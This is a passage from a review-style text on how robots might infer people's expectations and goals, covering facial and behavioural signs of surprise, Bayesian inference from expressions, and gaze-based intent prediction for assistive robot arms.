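The response may also weaken for reasons unrelated to the robot's behaviour. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot sometimes stopped unexpectedly, and people's error-related potentials were smaller when they did difficult mental arithmetic at the same time. In another experiment, people helped a robot explore a large virtual maze. Some became bored in the second half, and their responses to the robot's wrong turns weakened. An observer who saw only the weaker response might conclude that they had begun to expect the wrong turns.

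## Visible reactions to unexpected outcomes

A bystander can often see when a person is surprised. According to *Surprise* (Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel, 2012), the person may stop or delay what they are doing, turn towards the event, search for an explanation, question other people or exclaim "Oh!" In the full facial expression, the eyebrows go up, the eyes widen and the mouth opens. A camera and a microphone can record all of this without the person wearing sensors.

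### What each reaction implies

*Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, a review, describes how an observer can infer a person's state of mind from their expression. A positive or negative expression suggests whether the person wanted the outcome, and a surprised one suggests that they did not expect it. The table applies this to five possible user reactions when a robot brings them a drink.

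| Reaction | Did the user expect the outcome? | Did they want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | No | Either |
| Disappointment | Usually not; they expected or hoped for something better | No |
| Relief | Not with certainty; they thought something worse might happen | Yes |
| Confusion | No, and they cannot yet explain it | Either |
| Amusement | Usually not | Usually, or they do not mind |

Of the reactions in the table, only surprise and confusion depend mainly on expectation. A lottery player who expected to lose may still be disappointed, and an air passenger may be relieved to land after a storm even if they thought a crash was very unlikely. The table also starts from the person's feelings, but an observer can see only their behaviour.

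### How often surprised people look surprised

*Evidence for Strong Dissociation Between Emotion and Facial Displays* (Reisenzein, Bördgen and colleagues, 2006) found in eight experiments with 220 adults that people who feel surprised rarely show it on their faces. In the first experiment, people pressed a button to show where a dot had appeared. After 37 similar trials, the screen suddenly looked different. All but one person reported some surprise, and all but one reacted more slowly than usual. Only 3 of the 57 people filmed showed any part of a surprised expression, even counting the slightest eyebrow movement.

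Another experiment also measured what people expected. Coloured bars appeared in a fixed order, and participants had to work it out and predict each colour. By the 39th bar, 20 of the 22 participants could predict the whole sequence. The next bar was black instead of yellow. Participants rated their surprise at 7 out of 10 on average, but only two raised their eyebrows.

The table combines the results of all eight experiments. The last column comes from four of them, in which the researchers also asked people how they thought their faces had reacted.

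| Part of the expression | People who showed it on video | People who believed they had shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Raised eyebrows | 7% | 52% |
| Widened eyes | 5% | 50% |
| Open mouth | 1% | 28% |
| At least one of these | 11% | 76% |
| All three | 0% | not reported |

People's reports of their own facial expressions are a poor substitute for a recording. Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that people know they felt surprised, believe that surprise shows on the face, and conclude that it must have shown on theirs.

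People were no more expressive when the experimenter left the room, which suggests they weren't hiding their surprise because someone was watching. Nor was the surprise simply too weak, since people who rated their surprise highly showed part of the expression about as often as everyone else (12.6%). In one experiment, participants looking through photographs of faces came across their own, taken secretly a few minutes earlier. They found this very surprising, but only 2 of 23 showed any part of the expression.

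The researchers also tested whether the movements were too small to see by repeating the photograph experiment with electrodes over the muscle that raises the eyebrows. They found only two cases that the video had missed. The muscle became less active in 15 of the 28 participants. Reisenzein and colleagues think an unexpected event may briefly interrupt what a person is doing, including their facial movements.

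The expression was more common when people had to look for the cause of the surprise. In one experiment, strange tones came from a loudspeaker partly hidden behind a poster. Four of the seven people who looked towards it showed part of the expression, compared with one of the 13 who did not. This fits Darwin's suggestion that raising the eyebrows and widening the eyes help a person find and examine something unexpected. A robot that drops something behind a user may therefore produce more raised eyebrows than one that makes a mistake on the table in front of them.

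Most of the participants were students at a screen, and little was at stake. But the pattern seems to extend beyond these experiments. When people saw unexpected answers to quiz questions in an earlier study by Reisenzein, at most 34% showed part of the traditional expression of surprise in response to any one answer. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013), a review of laboratory experiments, concludes that only a minority of surprised people show even part of this expression. The link between amusement and smiling is much stronger.

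A surprised face can therefore be good evidence of surprise, while a face that does not change tells an observer very little. Suppose that 11% of surprised people show part of the expression, and that 1% of unsurprised people do. The second figure is roughly the rate in ordinary trials of the first experiment. If the observer thought at first that the person was as likely to be surprised as not, then

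$$P(\text{surprised} \mid \text{expression}) = \frac{0.11}{0.11 + 0.01} \approx 0.92, \qquad P(\text{surprised} \mid \text{no expression}) = \frac{0.89}{0.89 + 0.99} \approx 0.47$$

The first probability would be lower in a conversation, where people raise their eyebrows for many other reasons.

### Pauses, exclamations and second looks

Other behaviour was a more sensitive sign of surprise. In the experiment with dots, the change on the screen delayed people's responses by 435 milliseconds on average. When the tones came from the hidden loudspeaker, 12 of the 20 participants looked towards it or turned to the experimenter, and nine asked what the tones meant. When people saw their own photograph, 74% took a second look or tried to find out what had happened, usually by asking.

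A pause is useful as evidence of surprise only if the observer knows how quickly the person usually responds. Reisenzein and colleagues could compare each response with the same person's earlier responses to almost identical trials. But someone who works alongside a robot may rarely repeat a movement, and may pause because the next step is difficult.

The length of a pause is also an imperfect measure of how unexpected something was. When the change on the screen happened again ten trials later, people rated it as less surprising. Each of the five groups saw a different change, and four of them also paused for less time than before. The group that saw only a slight change in the background paused for longer. Most people in that group had not made out what changed the first time, and they apparently delayed pressing the button, which cleared the screen, to look more closely.

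What people say depends on who is there. Ten of the 12 people who saw their own photograph while the experimenter faced them said something like "hey" or "that's me", but only 4 of the 11 who were alone did so. An observer who relied on exclamations might conclude that the people who were alone were less surprised, although the two groups' surprise ratings did not differ significantly.

### Frowning at something neutral

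A person may frown at an outcome because it was unexpected rather than unwanted. *Corrugator activity confirms immediate negative affect in surprise* (Topolinski and Strack, 2015) tested how the face responds to surprising information that is neither good nor bad news. Twenty-eight people read 44 statements, half of them surprising (the invention of matches is attributed to Johnny Walker) and half not (women live longer than men). Electrodes recorded activity in the muscles that draw the eyebrows together, raise the eyebrows and lift the corners of the mouth. The researchers told participants that the electrodes measured skin conductance, to keep them from thinking about their faces.

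The frowning muscle was more active when people read surprising statements (p = 0.014), but the other two muscles measured showed no reliable difference. Participants had no obvious reason to care who invented matches, for example, so a frown doesn't necessarily mean that the person wanted a different outcome.

Topolinski and Strack suggest that surprising information is harder to process, and that this difficulty is briefly unpleasant. If so, the frown reflects a negative feeling about the difficulty, not about the fact itself. They acknowledge that people also frown when they make a mental effort, which would explain the result without any unpleasant feeling. They call the evidence preliminary because the sample was small, and the test of whether the three muscles responded differently fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

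A robot that treated every frown as disapproval might give up a quicker way of loading the dishwasher because the user frowned while working out what it was doing.

### What two expressions can reveal

An observer may learn more by comparing a person's face before and after an outcome. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, studied how people make this comparison. Participants read about Grace, who learns that a plane has crashed on a route that her colleague John often flies. Grace might want John to live or to die, and she might believe that he was on that plane or on a safe one. Participants then learned whether John had lived and saw one or two photographs of Grace's face. They judged how likely each combination of belief and desire was.

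Crossing the two beliefs, two desires and two outcomes gave eight conditions. The researchers chose photographs in which Grace looked happy before the news if she expected the outcome she wanted. After the news, she looked happy if she got the outcome she wanted, with some surprise if she had expected a different one.

Wu and colleagues compared the judgments with a Bayesian model:

$$P(B,D \mid A,O,R_0,R_1) \propto P(R_1 \mid B,D,A,O)\;P(R_0 \mid B,D,A)\;P(A \mid B,D)\;P(B,D)$$

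$B$ and $D$ are Grace's belief and desire, $A$ is her action, if she takes one, and $O$ is the outcome. $R_0$ and $R_1$ are her expressions before and after she knows the outcome. The last term is how plausible each combination of belief and desire was initially. If Grace does nothing, or participants see only her later expression, the model omits the corresponding term. Separate groups of people rated how plausible each expression or action would be for someone with a given belief and desire. The researchers put these ratings into the model and compared its results with the judgments of people who inferred Grace's beliefs and desires from the photographs.

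When participants saw only Grace's face after the news, they could usually tell what she had wanted but not what she had believed. They rated the correct combination of desire and belief highest in only two of the eight conditions, compared with all eight when they saw both faces.

A simplified example shows why the earlier facial expression helps. It leaves out surprise and assumes that each expression follows the rule nine times in ten. John dies, and Grace looks sad at the news but had smiled beforehand.

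| Grace wanted John to | She believed he was on | Before seeing her face | After seeing her sad face | After also seeing the earlier smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| live | the safe plane | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| live | the plane that crashed | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| die | the plane that crashed | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| die | the safe plane | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The sad face makes it 90% likely that Grace wanted John to live, but leaves it 50–50 whether she thought he was safe. The smile raises the probability that she thought he was safe to 82%. On its own, the smile would be as ambiguous as the push on the joystick, since Grace might want John to live and think he is safe, or want him to die and think he is on the other plane. The later sad face resolves this because the observer knows what Grace is reacting to.

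A robot can infer what a user expects from their visible reactions only if the user shows some feeling about what they think will happen. Someone who watches the robot's arm with a blank face and then looks disappointed has revealed what they wanted, but perhaps not what they expected.

Participants could see surprise in the mixed expressions when these were shown without a story, but they largely ignored it when judging what Grace had believed. Wu and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the surprise only made her happiness or sadness stronger. When the researchers used purely surprised faces, participants linked surprise to a false belief if John lived. If he died, they thought Grace would be equally likely to look surprised whether or not she had expected his death, perhaps because a death is shocking either way.

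In two further experiments, Grace put a white powder in John's coffee, thinking it was either sugar or poison. Participants who saw only her face afterwards now identified her belief correctly when the action made sense, such as when she wanted John to live and thought the powder was sugar. But if she wanted him to live and thought it was poison, they wrongly concluded that she thought it was sugar. Even with both faces, they rated the correct combination highest in only one of the four conditions where her action did not fit what she wanted and believed.

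The Bayesian model's results correlated with people's judgments at 0.95 or above in every experiment. When the model ignored Grace's expressions, the correlation fell to between 0.09 and 0.53. A statistical model that learned direct links between features of the event and people's judgments reached a typical correlation of 0.58 on conditions it was not trained on, compared with 0.96 for the Bayesian model.

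These correlations show that people's conclusions fit their own assumptions about how faces reflect beliefs and desires. The conclusions might still be wrong about a real person, because the researchers made Grace's face follow a rule that real faces follow less reliably, particularly for surprise. Some observers may also combine the evidence less well than the model does. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* reports that how far people combine a face with its context varies between individuals and emotions.

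### Learning from someone else's surprise

Surprise can reveal what a person expected even when it is obvious what they want. In *When Success Is Surprising*, Asaba, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed people two students who did equally well or equally badly at the same task. Their teacher was surprised by one student's result but not by the other's. When both students succeeded, the 60 adults chose the student whose success had not surprised the teacher as the better one in 93% of their choices. When both failed, they chose the student whose failure had surprised the teacher in 94%.

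A teacher presumably wants both students to succeed, so the difference in her reactions suggests what she expected of each. To infer the students' ability from her expectations, people also have to assume that she knows them well. Children aged six to eight reasoned this way, but those aged four and five did not as a group. The effect was much weaker when something other than the student's result surprised the teacher, so the older children were not simply associating a surprised face with a weaker or stronger student.

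Younger children can use some changes of expression to tell that a person expected something else. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, studied children with an average age of five. According to Asaba and colleagues, the study found that children of about this age could tell that someone had been wrong about what was in a box if the person's smile changed to a frown on seeing inside.

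The experiment with the teacher tested what people infer once they know that someone is surprised, not whether they can recognise surprise. The adults learned from captions which student had surprised her, and the children learned it from the experimenter. A system that used a camera to observe a real teacher would first have to detect her surprise and then identify which student had caused it.

### Detecting a robot's errors from people's reactions

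Engineers can train a program to recognise a robot's errors from the faces, voices and movements of people nearby, much as they do with EEG. Many face-analysis programs use action units, a standard set of codes for facial movements. *Spontaneous Facial Expressions and Micro-expressions Coding* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) links these codes to emotions, based on nearly 5,000 images from social networks and the experience of professional coders. In their summary, raising the outer part of the eyebrows is linked only to surprise, but raising the inner part can be linked to any of the six basic emotions except anger. About 40 students labelled each image with the emotion they thought it showed. A program that learns from such labels can recognise a face that looks surprised to other people, but would miss most of the surprised people in the experiments by Reisenzein and colleagues.

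A program that also uses smiles, speech and pauses could detect more, but may not work as well in a new setting. Only one of the 57 people on video smiled or laughed when the screen first changed in the experiment with dots, compared with 22 of the 23 who saw their own photograph. Of those 22, 11 of the 12 with company laughed, compared with 5 of the 10 who were alone. A program trained on people who laugh at a robot's mistakes in company might therefore miss the same mistakes when someone is at home alone. To find out, researchers would have to test it on people and tasks that were not in the training recordings.

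As with EEG, the program could be highly accurate at finding errors without detecting violated expectations. A user may wince at a mistake they expected, or laugh when the robot unexpectedly gets something right. A loud crash can make someone jump even if they knew the cup was about to fall, because startle is a reflex-like response to a sudden, intense sound.

Suppose a robot fails on 20 of 100 attempts. The user expects 10 of the failures, but is surprised by the other 10 and by 4 of the 80 successes. If a program that detected exactly these 14 surprises were judged as a detector of robot errors, it would appear to miss half the errors and give four false alarms. A program that detected all 20 failures would get a perfect score on the same test, even though the user had expected half of them.

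Researchers could find out which of these a program detects by comparing its responses to expected failures and unexpected successes. To learn what the user expected, they could ask before some attempts whether the user thinks the robot will succeed, much as people in the experiment with coloured bars predicted the next colour before they saw it. Asking might make the user watch more closely than usual, so the researchers would also need attempts on which they did not ask.

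## Inferring a user's intent from gaze in assistive robotics

Engineers who build assistive robots mostly use gaze to estimate what a person wants, not what they expect to happen. The typical user has little or no movement in their arms and has a robot arm on their wheelchair. They may steer it with a joystick, which moves in only two directions at a time, but the gripper can move in three and also turn. In an experiment in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), one stick moved the gripper horizontally in one mode and vertically in another, so someone reaching for a cup on a shelf would have to keep switching between the two.

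If a program can infer early which object the user wants, it can do much of the steering of the robot. Gaze is promising evidence because many people who cannot use their hands can still move their eyes, and people tend to look at an object before they reach for it.

### From a look to a movement of the arm

The eye tracker is often a pair of glasses, with cameras pointing at the eyes and another at the scene. It records where in the scene the user is looking. A program picks out the fixations and matches each one to an object. The robot usually has its own camera, so the program also has to find the same object in the robot's view. The program then calculates a probability for each possible goal, and the robot helps more as one goal becomes more probable.

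In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of using gaze. When gaze is an implicit input, the user looks around naturally and the program infers the goal. When it is an explicit input, the user selects an object by looking at it for a set time, called the dwell time.

With explicit selection, a user who only wants to look at something may select it by accident, which is known as the Midas touch problem. A longer dwell time makes this less likely, but the user then has to hold their gaze still for longer. Implicit inference can also go wrong, because people do not always attend to what they are looking at. In earlier research that Fischer-Janzen and colleagues cite, a participant pointed out that they could be looking at the interviewer while focusing on a bottle behind him or her.

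### Combining the joystick with gaze

Suppose the user pushes the stick in direction $u$ and looks at object $f$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that their goal is $g$:

$$P(g \mid u, f) \propto P(g)\,P(u \mid g)\,P(f \mid g)$$

$P(g)$ is the prior probability that $g$ is the goal. The other two terms are how likely the push and the look would be if $g$ were the goal.

For example, a cup and a bottle stand close together on the right of a table, and a bowl stands on the left. The user pushes right, which has a probability of 0.5 if they want the cup, 0.4 if they want the bottle and 0.1 if they want the bowl. They then look at the bottle. Suppose users look at an object at such a moment with probability 0.6 if they want it and 0.1 if they want something else.

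| Goal | Before | After the push | After the push and the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Bottle | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Bowl | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The push all but rules out the bowl, and the look separates the bottle from the cup.

A common way to turn this probability into help is to blend the user's command with the program's:

$$u_{\text{arm}} = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{user}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{program}}$$

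The program's share of control, $\alpha$, grows with its confidence in the most likely goal. If $\alpha$ is 0.8 and the user pushes forward at 5 cm per second while the program commands a move to the right at the same speed, the gripper moves 1 cm forward and 4 cm to the right each second. This is useful if the program has the right goal, but very annoying otherwise.

The Bayesian formula assumes that each piece of evidence is independent once the goal is fixed, but consecutive gaze recordings are not independent. An eye tracker that takes 50 recordings a second records a 0.2-second fixation ten times. In the example, each recording would multiply the odds of the bottle against the cup by six, so counting all ten separately would multiply the odds by about 60 million. A program has to treat them as one look. The push and the look may not be independent either, because they may have a common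 cause other than the goal, such as a mistaken belief about how the arm moves.

### Early work on gaze and joystick control

In 2016, Admoni and Srinivasa proposed using gaze to predict a user's intent for shared autonomy. Aronson, Admoni, Srinivasa and others then recorded where people looked while steering a robot arm with a joystick. Users make planning glances at the object they mean to reach next, and monitoring glances at the gripper or arm to check how it is moving. Planning glances are good evidence of the user's goal, but monitoring glances are weaker evidence because a user may check the gripper whatever they are reaching for.

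In *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, Aronson, AlMutlak and Admoni (2021) used a hidden Markov model to infer a user's goal from the order of the user's looks. In this kind of model, a person moves through a series of hidden states, each of which makes some observations more likely than others. Their model's predictions were better than those based on the joystick and those from models that only added up the looks.

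Aronson and Admoni (2022), in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, built a system that used both gaze and control input to predict a person's goal while they steered the robot. It performed better when gaze provided an earlier prediction, but poorly when it used only gaze, which was unreliable.

Predicting the user's goal early is useful because each joystick mode controls only some of the robot's directions of movement. Suppose one cup stands on a high shelf and another directly below it. A user in the horizontal mode pushes forward in either case, so the program has to use other evidence, such as a glance at the upper cup, to decide whether to raise the gripper. Aronson (2022), in *Control Input and Natural Gaze for Goal Prediction in Shared Control*, explains that an early prediction from gaze lets the program help in all directions, including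 those the user is not currently controlling.

### Recent systems that use gaze

Newer systems use artificial intelligence to work out what to do with the objects a user looks at. *Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called GAMMA, which uses a vision-language model, a program trained on images and text together. The user wears glasses with an eye tracker and looks at one or more objects for at least two seconds each. GAMMA marks these points with numbered dots on a picture from the robot's camera. It then prompts the model to identify the objects near the dots and work out what the user probably wants to do with them.

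A program can infer goals from gaze at several objects that it could not infer from gaze at one. A user who looks at a glass of milk and then at a microwave probably wants the milk in the microwave, and the robot has to open the microwave first, although the user looked at it second. GAMMA relies on what the model has learned about how people use such objects, so it does not need training on each task.

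Tay and colleagues compared five models. The best, a version of Google's Gemini, inferred the intent with 94% accuracy in 30 tabletop scenes that the researchers had set up. Its accuracy was 73% in 45 less controlled scenes, where it had to pick the right description out of ten. Choosing how to grasp the object was harder, and the version they used with people picked a suitable grasp only 60% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

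Six students without impairments then used both GAMMA and a panel of on-screen buttons, each of which moved the arm while the student looked at it. GAMMA took less than half as much of their time and required less mental effort, but four of the six preferred the panel. They liked having direct control and could correct the arm themselves when something went wrong, whereas GAMMA often needed another attempt.

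Before learning how either method worked, the students had used their natural gaze to show what they wanted. The researchers found that GAMMA's method could interpret the gaze of five of them. The sixth also looked at the robot, probably to monitor or coordinate its actions, so this student's gaze did not fit the assumption that people look only at the objects they want to use.

Another approach is to make the user's choice less ambiguous. In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms*, Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven (2026) attach small pictures to objects, such as a "Drink" symbol on a cup, and the user looks at a symbol to choose both the object and the task. When the user and the robot's camera faced the same objects and the program recognised them all, it passed on the correct choice 97.1% of the time.

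That figure comes from 74 selections by one member of the research team, and the robot did not move. The system did much worse when the user faced away from the robot's workspace and looked at a different set of objects. It should then have selected nothing, but it selected an object in front of the robot in 45 of 95 cases. Removing the symbols from the robot's side did not help, and the system made the same error in 61 of 98 cases. With a moving robot, this error could make the arm reach for the user's cup when the user had only glanced at a friend's.

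The same group tested a similar idea before building it, using a Wizard of Oz design, in which an experimenter secretly does the program's job. Twenty-four people without motor impairments selected objects by looking at them, while the experimenter watched their gaze on a screen and started the robot. About 70% of their selections would have worked with a dwell time (how long a person must look at an object to select it) of half a second. The rate was 92% for the cup but 38% for a piece of food, which was small and close to the user.

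The researchers also showed a video of the system to people with severe motor disabilities, relatives and medical professionals. Of the 34 people whose responses they analysed, 17 thought that they or the person they cared for could use it, three thought not, and the other 14 did not answer. Only 14 of the 34 had a severe motor disability. The people most likely to need these systems have therefore had little part in testing them.

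Gaze also has advantages for people who can use their hands, but they do not always prefer it. In *GEAR* (2025), 30 people directed a robot by gaze or touchscreen as it helped them assemble objects. Gaze reduced their workload, particularly in the more complex task, but nearly half preferred the touchscreen because it was familiar. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) tested gaze control in a simulation of a robotic arm on the Moon. People who chose targets by gaze and confirmed them finished sooner and with less effort than people who used a joystick. The joystick was better for placing objects precisely, because people could keep adjusting the arm.

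### Inferring intent without gaze

Some programs infer the goal only from how the user steers and what the robot can see. Belsare and colleagues wanted theirs to work without a list of possible goals. A camera on the robot's wrist finds the objects on the table, and the program gives each one a score:

$$c(g) = 0.3\,(u_{\text{user}} \cdot u_g) + 0.7\,e^{-d(g)}$$

The first term is large if the user is pushing towards object $g$, and $u_g$ is a step in that direction. The second is large if the gripper is close to the object, and $d(g)$ is the distance between them. The program then blends its command with the user's. The share given to the program's command rises with the highest score but never exceeds 0.8.

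Eighteen people tried the system on three tasks. When moving two objects onto stands, they were faster with the system than without help (p = 0.03) and used the joystick much less. Their times were within about 10% of those achieved with a comparison program that was given the exact position of every object.

In the second task, the target stood behind and between two other objects, and the researchers left it off the comparison program's list. The program could only treat the user's pushes as attempts to reach one of the two wrong objects and kept switching between them. One user thought the task was impossible and said the robot was stuck in an infinite loop. Nobody preferred this program. Users could still finish the task because they always kept at least a fifth of the control. They were much faster with the camera-based program, which could find the target.

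This failure can also occur with inputs other than joysticks. When a program's list of possible explanations omits the true one, the program has to attribute the evidence to the explanations on the list. A gaze-based program that considers only goals will therefore attribute a look to those goals even when the look has some other cause.

The program in *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) also finds possible targets with a camera, then raises the probability of those the gripper approaches. The researchers tested it on recordings of one operator making tea, fetching medicine and packing a bag. The correct target was among the program's candidates in all 20 steps. On average, the program settled on it after 3.7 seconds, about 50 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it.

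Given these results, gaze could do little to speed up the prediction in such slow tasks. But the results do not show that the program could help anyone, since it only analysed recordings and never moved the arm. The operator also kept still for 10 seconds before each step so that the program could process the scene. In three of the 20 steps, the program rated the correct target most likely from the start, so that prediction cannot have come from the operator's movements. The program was least stable with small tea bags that looked alike. In one trial, it immediately rated the correct bag most likely, but that bag stayed the top prediction for only 67% of the remaining time. Gaze might have helped there if the eye tracker was precise enough to show which bag the operator was looking at.

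### Using fixation time to infer a reward

Gaze during a demonstration can also help a robot learn what a person wants. Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, tested this with a task in which two instructions led to the same action. A yellow bowl stood to the left of a red plate, with a gap between them. The researchers asked people to put a ladle either to the left of the plate or to the right of the bowl. Both places were in the gap, so a robot that saw only where the ladle ended up could not tell which instruction the person had followed.

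The difference would matter once someone moved the plate. A robot that had learned to put the ladle next to the plate should put it at the plate's new position, while one that had learned to put it next to the bowl should still put it by the bowl.

Twenty people took part, half of whom had worked with robot arms before, though the researchers had to discard some of the recordings. Participants demonstrated the task both with their own hands and by moving the robot's arm. On average, they looked longer at the plate or the bowl when the instruction mentioned it. The difference was significant when they used their own hands (p < 0.01), but when they moved the robot's arm, it was significant only for the novices.

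Saran and colleagues added this information to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which calculates how probable each possible reward function is given a demonstration:

$$P(R \mid D, G) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R \mid G)$$

$R$ is the reward function, $D$ is the demonstration and $G$ is the gaze data. $P(D \mid R)$ comes from the softmax rule. In the standard method, the last term is a prior that does not depend on gaze.

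The reward function says how good each place on the table is for the ladle. It has five points for each object, one at the centre and four around it, and each point has a weight that adds to the value of nearby places. Saran and colleagues add up the weights for each object $i$ to get $w_i$, and compare them with $f_i$, the time the person spent looking at it:

$$P(R \mid G) = -\sum_{i,j} I_{ij}\,\frac{f_i}{f_j}$$

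$I_{ij}$ is 1 if the person looked longer at object $i$ than at object $j$ but the reward function gives $i$ less weight, and 0 otherwise. The formula as printed is never positive, so it cannot be a probability, but it makes sense as the logarithm of one, up to a constant. If a person looks at the plate for six seconds and the bowl for two, a reward function that gives the bowl more weight gets a penalty of 3. On the logarithm reading, that reward function is about 20 times less probable than one that gives the plate more weight.

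The researchers then simulated 100 arrangements of the bowl and plate. They measured how much value the robot lost by following the reward function it had inferred instead of the one that matched the instruction.

| Demonstrations | Instruction | Loss without gaze | Loss with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, with the person's own hands | right of bowl | 0.678 | 0.046 |
| Five, with the person's own hands | left of plate | 0.036 | 0.021 |
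| Five, moving the robot's arm | right of bowl | 0.619 | 0.329 |
| Five, moving the robot's arm | left of plate | 0.081 | 0.032 |
| One, with the person's own hands | right of bowl | 0.486 | 0.098 |
| One, with the person's own hands | left of plate | 0.184 | 0.120 |
| One, moving the robot's arm | right of bowl | 0.073 | 0.043 |
| One, moving the robot's arm | left of plate | 0.666 | 0.225 |

Gaze reduced the loss in every case, by an average of 67% for five demonstrations with the person's own hands and 54% for five with the robot's arm. Without gaze, the method usually did well on one instruction and badly on the other, as one would expect if it had no good way to choose between them. The experiment had only one simple task and two relevant objects, so it shows that gaze can resolve this kind of ambiguity but not how often it does.

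Gaze was less informative when people moved the robot's arm, because they kept glancing at the gripper. In a pouring task, their gaze changed target about 12 times as often as when they used their own hands, though demonstrations with the arm also took minutes rather than seconds. Novices spent more time than experts looking at the gripper, but the difference was not significant in either task. Saran and colleagues suggest that novices looked at it more because they often struggled with the arm.

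If the suggestion is right, those glances were evidence about how well people understood the arm, but the method doesn't use them. It adjusts the reward based on the total time a person looked at each object, so it also discards what the arm was doing during each look.

### When the user misjudges how the arm moves

These methods all treat a look as evidence of the user's goal, or of the reward they are trying to obtain, but not of what they think the arm will do. The methods work as long as the user understands the arm, or at least looks at the same things as someone who does.

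Suppose a user wants a cup straight ahead of the gripper, and there is a vase further to the right. The arm moves straight ahead when the user pushes the stick forward, but the user thinks it veers right as it extends. They watch the gripper, look at the vase because they are afraid of hitting it, and push the stick forward and to the left to compensate.

A program that assumes the user understands the arm has two explanations to choose from. Suppose that it starts with equal probabilities for the cup and the vase, and ignores the look at the gripper because users might do that with either goal. The look at the vase has a probability of 0.6 if the vase is the goal and 0.1 if the cup is. The push to the left is odd in both cases. Suppose its probability is 0.1 for someone who wants the cup and 0.05 for someone who wants the vase. The probability that the user wants the vase is then

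$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1} = 0.75$$

The program therefore mistakenly steers the gripper to the right, towards the vase. The user sees the arm veer to the right, as they expected. This seems to confirm their false belief, and they push harder to the left.

A program that also modelled the user's beliefs could reach a different conclusion from the same push and look. Suppose it assigns a prior probability of 10% to the user believing that the arm veers. A user who believes this and wants the cup has an 80% chance of pushing left, and is as likely to look at the vase as a user who wants the vase.

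| The user wants | The user thinks the arm | Before | Probability of the push | Probability of the look | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | moves straight | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| cup | veers right | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| vase | moves straight | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| vase | veers right | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

The cup is now the more likely goal, at 63%, and the probability that the user thinks the arm veers has risen from 10% to 60%. The most informative evidence is that the user looked at the vase and steered away from it. Someone who wanted the vase would be unlikely to steer away from it, and someone who wanted the cup and understood the arm would have little reason to look at the vase or steer away from it.

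Other looks can mislead a goal-only program. If the user looks at an empty patch of table where they think the gripper will arrive, a program that matches each fixation to the nearest object would count it as a look at that object. If the user watches the gripper as it passes in front of a bottle, the program may record a look at the bottle.

Real users also look at things other than their goal because of how they think a system works. *ASHA* (2022) trained a program to turn people's gaze into movements of an arm that reached for bottles on a shelf. Some users looked at the bottle they wanted. One looked at the edge of a glass door that was in the way, to get the arm to move it first. Five exaggerated their gaze to correct the arm, looking further in the direction they wanted it to go.

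Someone who looks too far left because the arm has drifted right must think that looking there will bring it back. They are using their gaze as a control, like the joystick, so where they look depends on how they believe the arm will respond. In the Wizard of Oz study by Fischer-Janzen and colleagues, two people were unsure whether the robot would stop if they looked away during a task. A user who thought it would stop might keep staring at an object long after choosing it.

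### Estimating the user's belief from the same data

To estimate what the user believes about the arm, a program would have to treat that belief as a second unknown, alongside the goal. Let $\theta$ describe the arm as the user imagines it, for instance how far it veers and how quickly it responds. The program would then calculate

$$P(g, \theta \mid u, f) \propto P(g)\,P(\theta)\prod_{t} P(u_t \mid s_t, g, \theta)\;P(f_t \mid s_t, u_t, g, \theta)$$

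where $s_t$ is the position of the arm and the objects at time $t$, $u_t$ is the user's push, and $f_t$ is where they look.

The first term in the product is the probability of the push for someone who has goal $g$ and believes $\theta$. Reddy and colleagues used this kind of model to estimate internal dynamics from actions. The second term would be new. For each possible belief, the program would calculate where the user expects the gripper to be a moment later and what they think it might hit. It would then calculate how likely they are to look there rather than at their goal, the gripper or something irrelevant.

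Researchers would have to measure how people divide their looks between these places, which could vary from person to person. Like Reddy and colleagues, they could start with several tasks whose goals are known. To check the estimates, they could occasionally stop the arm and ask the user to point to where it would have gone.

The program would also have to let $\theta$ change as the user watches the arm. When help is switched on, the user is learning about the arm and the program at the same time, and their beliefs about the two may be hard to separate.

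A system that combines joystick input with gaze already records most of the necessary data, including how the user moves the joystick, where they look and the position of the arm. But none of the systems described here uses gaze to estimate a user's beliefs about the arm's dynamics. The closest is a proposal by Aronson and Admoni (2020), in *Eye Gaze for Assistive Manipulation*, to detect from a user's gaze when they believe something is wrong with the robot's behaviour, so that the robot can avoid risky movements. In a thesis proposal, Aronson planned to build and test a system that would respond to such concern by avoiding collisions, but his finished thesis is about predicting goals.

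In the vase example, such a system might detect that the user was worried and keep the gripper away from the vase, which would be much better than steering towards it. But the system would respond the same way whether the arm was about to hit the vase or the user only thought so, and it would not learn why the user kept pushing left.

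## How noisy the signals are

A program that used gaze to estimate what a user believes about a robot arm could go wrong in four ways. The eye tracker may record the wrong place or lose track of the eye. The user may expect something but not look ahead to it. They may use their eyes differently from the people whose data the program learned from. They may also consistently look slightly to one side of the place they have in mind. Averaging over many looks reduces random errors, but it can't make up for missing looks or correct a constant error.

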